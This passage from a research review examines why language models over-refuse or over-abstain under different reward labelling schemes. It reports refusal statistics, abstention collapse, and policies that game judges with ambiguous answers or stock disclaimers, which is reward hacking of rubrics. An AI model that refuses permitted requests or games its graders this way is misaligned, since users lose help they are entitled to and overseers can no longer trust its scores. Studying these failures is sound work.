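| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% |

The reward models trained on harmlessness scored a refusal higher almost every time, whether or not the prompt was dangerous. A policy trained on such a reward would probably learn to over-refuse, even though the labels were all equally fine-grained. This bias can therefore arise without a mismatch in granularity.

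Tanwar and Atanasova describe the mixed models' lower scores as interference between the two objectives. On these two tests, though, only the mixed models distinguished dangerous prompts from harmless ones well. They preferred refusals on 86% of the dangerous prompts and 36% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% and 94% for the harmlessness models and 12% and 9% for the helpfulness models. Interference is a more convincing explanation on other tests, such as refusing dangerous requests, where the mixed models scored 41.6% and the harmlessness models 95.8%.

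To find where the objectives interfere, the researchers identified the 10% of neurons that were most active for each objective. About half were shared, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

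They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-objective model into the mixed one. On an agreement scale from −1 to 1, the two sources had opposing effects on safety tasks (−0.5), while copying random neurons scored +0.375. The score on helpfulness tasks was only −0.04, so the evidence of conflict comes mainly from the safety tests. The experiment used small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and trained no policies, so the effect on actual refusals is unknown.

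### Telling these causes from a label effect

None of these four studies varied how fine-grained the labels were while keeping the data fixed. Lee and colleagues came closer when they rounded a judge's probabilities to yes or no, and they found no consistent increase in over-refusal. The changes in training data had much larger effects, but on different models, so the studies can't show what share of over-refusal each cause explains.

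If refusal triggers cause over-refusal, models should mostly refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful training prompts, however finely developers grade the answers. Changing how finely the labels grade answers should affect refusals even on prompts without that resemblance if the labels are the cause. Xue and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment could test this by training a model on each combination of benign dataset and label type. The model trained on trigger-matched benign data still refused 57.1% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, more than three times the rate before training, so labels or other causes may also contribute.

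Coarse labels could explain the over-refusal in the Qwen Team's guard-only experiment, but so could training only on harmful prompts, which may have taught the model to refuse harmless prompts with similar wording. The results of the mixed training in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* are just as ambiguous, because rewarding answers to harmless prompts could have weakened the model's association between certain wording and refusal, as well as discouraging refusals.

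The gradient explanation is harder to separate from the effect of coarse labels. If a finer reward leads a policy to give varied partial answers to harmful prompts instead of one stock refusal, the gradients from those prompts might become less alike and affect harmless prompts less. Researchers could check this by comparing the gradients for the same answers under yes/no and graded rewards. Similarly, for the reward models, they could replace the harmlessness comparisons with yes/no labels on the same answers and check whether the mixed models prefer refusals on more than 36% of harmless prompts.

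### How common is over-refusal now?

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested older open-weight models on harmless and toxic prompts in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, using another language model to classify each response. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Toxic prompts answered unsafely, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
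| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 0% | 29.7% |

About half the models refused fewer than 3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Across all the models, over-refusal had almost no correlation with unsafe answers (−0.03). Qwen2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a model can be safe without refusing many harmless prompts. This comparison across models doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single model, where more safety training can still increase refusals.

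Some refusals looked like responses to surface cues. In ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish.

Measured over-refusal can depend more on the benchmark than on the model. Llama-2-7B refused 10.4% of harmless OR-Bench prompts in the audit, but Chen, Hao and colleagues found that its chat version failed to answer 73.5% of the harmless prompts in their OR-Bench-Hard test, which were selected for difficulty.

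Recent proprietary models rarely refuse benign requests in their developers' own tests. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model refused 0.06% of benign requests in Anthropic's single-turn evaluation, compared with 0.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also places Claude Opus 5 among the recent models that over-refuse least. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

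These tests measure the model itself, but separate filters can also cause refusals. *Fable* is the version with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its general index, Fable 5 handed over to an older model on roughly 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

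Anthropic adjusted the filters for Fable 5.1 to block fewer requests by mistake, though it accepts that they still block some benign ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards in the same two areas for the model released that November. Finer labels in the policy's training would not stop the filters from blocking benign requests, but finer labels in the filters' own training might.

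## What does one extra label change when models learn to say they do not know?

Most of the safety experiments so far changed something besides the labels, such as the training prompts, the judge or the policy text. Factual questions have known answers, so researchers can keep the questions, the model and the algorithm the same and change only how they label an abstention, an answer in which the model says it does not know. An abstention counts as wrong when there are two labels but gets its own label when there are three.

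Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

An abstention earns −1, and $2p-1$ is never below −1, so guessing is at least as good as abstaining even when the model knows almost nothing. If an abstention instead earns 0, answering is better only when $2p - 1 > 0$, so the model has to be right more than half the time. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this threshold is the same however hard the training questions are.

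The threshold depends on the third label's score. If an abstention scores $a$, answering is better when $p > (1+a)/2$. Setting $a = -0.5$ lowers the threshold to 25%, and setting $a = 0.5$ raises it to 75%.

### TruthRL's third label

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards using GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. Another language model checked each answer against a reference. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks when the models also received retrieved documents. The abstention rates are 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

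| Model | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Two labels | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three labels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Two labels | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three labels | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The third label cut Llama's wrong answers by 29 percentage points and its right answers by 8. Abstaining at random would also have reduced its errors, but it would not have changed the accuracy of the remaining answers. That accuracy rose from 52% with two labels to 70% with three, so Llama was abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the three-label model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-label model got nearly all of them wrong.

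During training with two labels, abstention quickly fell almost to zero. GRPO partly explains this. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, both receive a reward of −1 and neither has an advantage, so training never favours the abstention. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstention receives a lower reward than that answer. With three labels, the abstention receives a higher reward than the wrong answer.

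Wei and colleagues found that abstention rose in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with at least one right answer. They describe the second kind of group as penalising abstention, but an abstention has a negative advantage only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the 50% threshold again. If a group has one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, its average reward is −0.25, so the abstentions have a positive advantage.

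They also varied the reward for abstaining. On CRAG, Llama abstained on 15.4% of questions when that reward was −0.5, 24.0% when it was 0 and 33.7% when it was 0.5. The share of wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then to 15.8%.

Other experiments found much less control. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Granite model on multiple-choice medical questions. The model never abstained when abstaining earned −0.5 and always abstained when it earned 0.3. It was right about half the time. If it could not tell which questions it knew, and right and wrong answers earned 1 and −1, answering would earn about 0 on average. Its best strategy would then be to always answer when abstaining earned less than that and never answer when abstaining earned more.

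In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that retraining with different abstention rewards barely changed how many questions a model answered. One reason may be that training divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions. Whether an abstention earns 0 or −0.9, its advantage is about +1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, the third label therefore has the same effect whatever its reward, as long as it earns more than a wrong answer.

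### When abstention takes over

The same three-label reward can also make a model abstain on everything. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, without retrieved documents. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes tested. At the smallest, 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained every time. Learning then stopped because all the responses in each group earned the same reward.

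Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to the groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups all push the model toward abstaining, and at the start they were the most common of the groups that affect how often it abstains. The model can therefore stop answering before it has practised recalling what it knows.

Their remedy, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group of eight answers to each question. If at least one of the eight is right, right answers get a reward of 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain two-label reward, which gives no advantage to either wrong answers or abstentions when a group contains only those two. In the second, all the questions use the new rule.

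The next table shows the results on NaturalQuestions. The last column is right answers minus wrong answers, the score that the fixed three-label reward measures.

| Model | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| | Two labels | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| | Three labels, fixed | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
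| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| | Two labels | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
| | Three labels, fixed | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

Gao and colleagues' own reliability score favours KARL for both models. By right minus wrong, KARL is better for Llama but worse for Qwen, whose wrong answers rose from 5.1% to 24.2%. The new rule encourages more guessing. If the other seven attempts at a question are all answers, an abstention earns 1 only when all seven are wrong, so on raw rewards answering is better when

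$$p > (1-p)^7$$

This holds once $p$ exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward. So KARL both avoids the trap and lowers the threshold for answering, and either effect could explain the higher accuracy.

KARL still distinguishes three outcomes, but it uses only two reward values within any one group, and which outcomes share a value varies between groups. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar, rewarding abstention on questions that the original model never got right in 256 attempts. Adding this to the three-label reward lowered Llama's right-minus-wrong score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues suspect that the list of unknown questions went out of date as the model learned, a problem KARL avoids by checking each new group.

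A third label cannot reinforce abstention if the model never abstains during training. When Gao and colleagues used only two labels in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second. The training questions matter too. After training on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, KARL's model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

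The judge can also cause over-abstention. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, their model answered 3.6% of CRAG questions wrongly and none correctly, and abstained on the rest. Simple checks often reject right answers worded differently from the reference. If a check rejects a share $e$ of right answers, and the model is right with probability $p$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $p(1-e) > 0.5$. A model that is right 80% of the time would do better to abstain once $e$ exceeded 37.5%. A judge that rejects too many acceptable overviews can cause over-refusal in the same way.

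The extra label also gave the policy a new way to exploit the judge. When Gao and colleagues had one language model label each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "abstained", the policy learned to write ambiguous answers. The judge could count such an answer as correct if it contained the right one and as an abstention otherwise, so the policy avoided the penalty for errors. Gao and colleagues stopped this by detecting abstentions with a fixed list of phrases and sending only the other answers to the judge.

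### How the collapse happens

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive conditions under which a model stops answering even the questions it knows. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one $-\lambda$ and an abstention 0. If the chance of being right is $q$, answering earns on average

$$m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

which is positive when $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $\lambda = 4.5$ it is about 82%.

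In their model, the policy first decides whether to answer, and does so with probability $\sigma(v)$. Training adjusts $v$, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages it from moving away from its original value $v_0$. For a single question, $v$ changes at the rate

$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the penalty. Both are multiplied by $\sigma'(v)$, which is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. Both terms therefore shrink as the policy stops answering, including the penalty term that should push it back toward answering.

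This doesn't cause a collapse if each question has its own $v$. Each $v$ then settles at $v_0 + m/\beta$, and when $\beta$ is small, the policy answers the questions worth answering and abstains on the others. A collapse can happen when questions share parameters, because lowering $v$ for hard questions also lowers it for easy ones. Suppose $\lambda = 4.5$, and 80% of questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, while the rest are easy, with a 95% chance. The average reward for answering is −3.125 on a hard question and 0.725 on an easy one. Weighted by how common they are, the hard questions push towards abstaining about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push towards answering.

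The collapse therefore requires that answering every question loses points on average, that the questions share a limited signal for deciding whether to answer, and that abstaining is a separate action that training can reinforce. Under these conditions and some technical assumptions, Che and colleagues prove that the average reward rises towards zero, with its distance from zero shrinking roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. A developer watching the reward would see steady improvement while the model answered fewer and fewer questions. The policy can eventually learn to tell easy questions from hard ones and recover, but this may take an extremely long time.

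GRPO also changes the effective penalty. If a group of eight has seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. Once answers are rare, the effect is the same as setting $\lambda = 1$, so the threshold for answering moves back to 50%. A developer who chose $\lambda = 4.5$ to prevent guessing would then reward answers to questions the model gets right only 60% of the time.

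To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy questions, using an algorithm that does not divide by the spread of the rewards. In all three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and then partly recovered.

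These runs restricted the model's first token to either an answer token or a refusal token. Che and colleagues have not tested abstentions written in free text.

To explain why the three-label reward succeeded in *TruthRL*, Che and colleagues note that it subtracts 1 for each error, so GRPO's distortion of the penalty had no effect. They also suggest that answering everything may not have lost points, because retrieved documents make questions easier. The published figures partly support this second explanation. Before training, 53% of Llama's attempted answers on CRAG were right when it had documents, just above the threshold. In Gao and colleagues' experiment without documents, the figure on NaturalQuestions was 41%.

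But Wei and colleagues also tested models without documents. Only 39% of Qwen's attempted answers on CRAG were right before training, and after training with three labels it still answered about a third of the questions. An ordinary training run therefore does not always make a model stop answering entirely, even when its answers lose points on average.

### Taking abstention out of training

Che and colleagues' repair removes abstention from the policy's choices. During training, the model has to answer every question and report its confidence $c$. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

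$$r = \alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

The squared term is smallest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. After training, developers withhold any answer whose confidence is below their threshold. Because the model always answers, no group can consist entirely of abstentions, and developers can change the threshold without retraining.

The reward for a correct answer, $\alpha$, has to be large enough that the model doesn't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. With $\alpha = 0$, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average if it tries to answer correctly and reports 30% confidence, but it could earn 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. With $\alpha = 2$, it earns 1.39 on average for the honest attempt and still 1 for the deliberate error. Che and colleagues show that any $\alpha$ above 1 removes the incentive to answer wrongly.

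With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence passed the threshold on about 80% of the questions it knew well, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% and 94% on the same two measures. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether the method would work with confidence stated in words.

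This fix again labels answers only as right or wrong. The finer information comes from the model's own estimate, which is calibrated during training against many of these coarse labels. Zhang and colleagues also train with two labels, but use a separate confidence estimator to decide when to abstain. At the same share of questions answered, their error rate averaged 1.5 points lower than that of models trained with *TruthRL*'s reward, and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons.

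After training with the third label, about 84% of the models' abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong, almost exactly the rate for a good confidence estimator applied to the original model. The trained models did better than that estimator because they gave better answers, not because they were better at choosing when to abstain. A third label is thus one way to stop a two-label reward from encouraging guesses, but a confidence threshold applied afterwards seems to work about as well.

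### How far does this apply to refusals?

Abstaining and refusing are both fallbacks that earn a known reward, while a real attempt earns more if it succeeds and less if it fails. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies this kind of choice in general. If the fallback earns $b$ and an attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, attempting is better when $pr > b$. The parked-car example has the same form when the rewards are multiplied. Refusing with advice is the fallback, and giving a general overview is the attempt.

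Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on logic problems, computer code and school mathematics, with "I don't know" as the fallback. No run collapsed if $pr$ exceeded $b$ at the start. When $pr$ started slightly below $b$, some models recovered because training raised their success rate. A control experiment on the logic problems rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. Every control run that started with $pr$ below $b$ collapsed, because better attempts were not rewarded more often. A safety judge that fails good overviews at random would have a similar effect, because the policy could not raise its pass rate by writing better ones.

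However, the coarse labels err in opposite directions, since abstentions count as failures under a right/wrong label and refusals count as successes under a safe/unsafe label. The closest safety counterpart to *TruthRL*'s third label is the Qwen Team's hybrid reward, which usually placed refusals between unsafe and helpful answers but also added a helpfulness score.

Unnecessary abstentions are also much easier to identify than unnecessary refusals. Che and colleagues could make a model answer the questions it had abstained on and compare its answers with the reference answers. A developer could make a model answer a prompt it had refused, but someone would have to judge whether the answer was safe, and raters sometimes disagree. Refusing is also sometimes the best response, whereas a right answer is always better than an abstention on these benchmarks.

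The repair would be harder to transfer for the same reason. A model could report its confidence that an answer is safe, but training would calibrate that confidence against a judge's verdicts. If the judge consistently marked harmless overviews of some topic as unsafe, the model would learn to report low confidence in them, and they would be withheld for falling below the confidence threshold.

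## Do many small judgements give finer control, or more to game?

Adding a label for abstentions gave a single judgement a third possible verdict. Developers can instead have a judge answer several narrow questions and combine the verdicts into one reward. The extra questions can make the reward reflect an answer's specific faults more precisely, but they also give the policy more ways to raise its reward without improving its answers.

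### Separate rewards for separate errors

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) replaced one overall reward with three narrow ones. The model being trained wrote paragraph-length answers to factual questions, using passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information. A separate reward model was trained for each kind.

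The relevance model scored each piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons, and the factual model scored each whole sentence. Both gave +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The completeness model learned from comparisons and gave the whole answer one score. Each reward came at the end of the text it covered, so training could reinforce or discourage that part.

The same annotators also compared whole answers, and the researchers used those comparisons to train a single reward model, which they then used to train a second policy. Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, annotators rated the three-reward policy's answer better overall 30.5% of the time and worse 24.5% of the time, with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap of 61 wins to 49. The three-reward policy had a clearer lead in completeness (19.5% against 9.5%) and made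 fewer errors of the other two kinds.

The three rewards differed from the single one in both the number of criteria and the amount of text each verdict covered. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues changed only the amount of text. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using the same toxicity classifier in two ways. One reward scored the finished text, while the other scored how much each new sentence changed the toxicity. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so the experiment mainly changed how credit was divided among the sentences. For the most toxic of four samples per prompt, average toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and to 0.081 with the sentence reward. This is good evidence that locating an error helps, at least when the error is as local as a toxic sentence.

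Separate rewards also let developers adjust the balance between qualities. Wu and colleagues fixed the weight on facts at 0.5 and on completeness at 0.3, and varied the weight on relevance. The scores below come from the three reward models.

| Weight on relevance | Text judged relevant | Sentences judged correct | Completeness score | Length, relative to middle row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 76% |
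| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 111% |

A higher weight on relevance made the answers shorter and more direct, but less complete and less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance reward made the policy less likely to use background material in the passages, which was usually correct.

They also removed each reward in turn. Without the relevance reward, answers grew 76% longer and copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual reward, the policy answered directly and invented many of its facts. The policy therefore behaved reasonably only because each reward limited how far it could game the others.

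### A safety score built from yes/no statements

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used narrow judgements to control refusals. They split a safety policy into true-or-false propositions about the answer, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or complies with at least part of the request. A grader language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The reward used these probabilities, so it was finely graded even though each proposition could only be true or false.

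The policy specified whether the model should comply with each prompt, refuse briefly or, for some requests about self-harm, refuse with more empathy. A refusal therefore counted in an answer's favour on some prompts and against it on others. If $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for proposition $i$, the total reward was

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The sum also included a few broader features, such as the probability that the answer was ideal for that kind of prompt.

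Mu and colleagues fitted the weights $w_i$ to examples instead of choosing them by hand. A language model wrote four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. The safety policy determines how the four should rank. For every pair in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, the researchers minimised a hinge loss:

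$$L = \max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

The loss is zero if the better answer's total reward is at least 1 higher than the worse answer's, and 0.6 if it is only 0.4 higher. Because the loss uses the total reward, fitting makes the safety weights large enough to overturn the helpfulness model's ranking where the policy requires it. This avoids the hidden weighting that comes from adding two labels on unrelated scales. Each kind of response had only about 20 weights, so fitting them took a few minutes on a laptop.

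The baseline used human labels with more levels. Trained annotators rated four answers to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reward model learned from the resulting comparisons. Researchers who knew the safety policy then judged answers from three finished models without seeing which model wrote each one. The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it.

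| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules reduced over-refusal from about 15% to 3%, but also made the model somewhat less safe. On the safe prompts in XSTest, the model trained with rules refused 0.5%, against 4.5% for the one trained on human ratings. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, the model trained with rules gave unsafe answers 4.0% of the time, against 0.2% with human ratings and 30.7% with helpfulness training alone. The gap between 4.0% and 30.7% is a better reason to use the rules than their F1 lead over helpfulness training, which is about as large as the uncertainty in the scores.

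The experiment doesn't show that many yes/no judgements are better than one seven-point rating. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human ratings refused every safe prompt in their evaluation. They traced this to the comparison data, which had too few low-rated refusals of safe prompts, and fixed the data before the run in the table. The remaining over-refusal could have the same cause.

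The grader's quality also mattered. The smallest grader tested judged 44% of the propositions correctly and the largest 94%. With larger graders, the trained model over-refused less and its safety stayed about the same. This fits the earlier calculation for parked cars, in which refusing was the better choice because the judge often marked acceptable answers as failures.

### Adding up a checklist

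Rubrics apply the same idea to any kind of request, usually with criteria written for each prompt. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), technical reports suggest that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 have used such criteria to train models or prepare data.

The usual reward is a weighted sum. In the version given by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model judges whether an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets each of $m$ criteria, and the reward is

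$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a common mistake 0.9.

With $m$ yes/no criteria there are $2^m$ patterns of verdicts, so ten criteria allow 1,024. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward can have a different value for each pattern, while a single yes/no verdict allows only two values. Early in training, when almost every answer is flawed, the extra values let GRPO favour a partly correct answer over a useless one.

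The reward usually has far fewer possible values, because different patterns can add up to the same total. With ten equally weighted criteria, it has only 11 possible values, and 252 patterns earn exactly 0.5. Unequal weights separate some of these patterns but not all. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, an important criterion and an optional one together count as much as an essential one. An answer that misses the correct diagnosis could therefore get the same reward as one that gives it.

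Many criteria also fail to separate the answers in a group. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, received the same verdict for every answer to a prompt. When the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts, such a criterion has no effect on the advantages.

Averaging over many criteria can also reduce noise. If the judge's errors on ten equally weighted criteria are independent and equally large, then by Bhattarai and colleagues' formula the average has a tenth of the noise variance of a single criterion. The errors don't average out when they share a cause, such as a judge that gives credit for vague answers on every criterion.

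To test whether the verdicts should be separate, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with two rewards based on the same kind of rubric. For one, the judge scored each criterion and the researchers added the scores. For the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The single score produced the strongest results overall. The researchers say that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle".

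Another of their experiments suggests that a rubric helps by telling the judge what to look for. The benefit doesn't seem to come from giving the reward more levels, since a ten-point score has fewer than a long rubric can produce. The experiment used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers with rubrics written by physicians. All the policies in the table trained on a single score from 1 to 10.

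| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

HealthBench uses rubrics too, so these scores would miss any decline in qualities that the rubrics leave out.

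### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues replace fixed points with a method borrowed from educational testing, which they call Rubric Response Theory. It treats the criteria as exam questions that all measure one underlying quality, $z$. Criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The probability that an answer meets the criterion is

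$$P(c_j = 1) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when $z = b_j$. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, after allowing for a prior belief that most answers have middling quality. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and training keeps updating those predictions as the policy changes.

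Suppose two equally weighted criteria each have a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of 0 and 1. Under a weighted sum, an answer that meets only the easier one would tie with an answer that meets only the harder one. With a standard normal prior, their estimated qualities are about 0.25 and 0.30, so GRPO can reinforce the second answer more.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over the weighted sum. With a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1. Each result comes from one training run. The method reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting and produced shorter answers. With verdicts on only the most informative half of the criteria, it still did about as well on the 4-billion-parameter model as a weighted sum of all of them.

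However, difficulty is different from importance. Telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance is easy but essential, and this method has no separate way to mark it as essential. The method also assumes that meeting any criterion indicates better quality, which is false if the policy learns to meet some criteria without writing better answers.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that policies do learn this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. A panel of three more capable models then checked the judge's verdicts.

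Some of the gaming exploited the judge's mistakes. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

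In about a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge gave credit for an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Splitting such criteria in two might prevent these mistakes, but it would also let the policy earn part of the reward by meeting only the easier requirement.

The second problem lay in the rubrics, and a better judge did not solve it. The panel compared the original model with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

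The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items by what the judge had to check. Items that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, had 90.2% of the weight. Items that required a claim to be true or something to be absent had 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and made more false claims.

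Many of the safety items asked for a warning or disclaimer, so a policy could satisfy them by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer, whether or not the advice was safe. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a plausible route to higher scores, but their evidence is correlational. They did not test the explanation directly by retraining the policy with more weight on avoiding errors.

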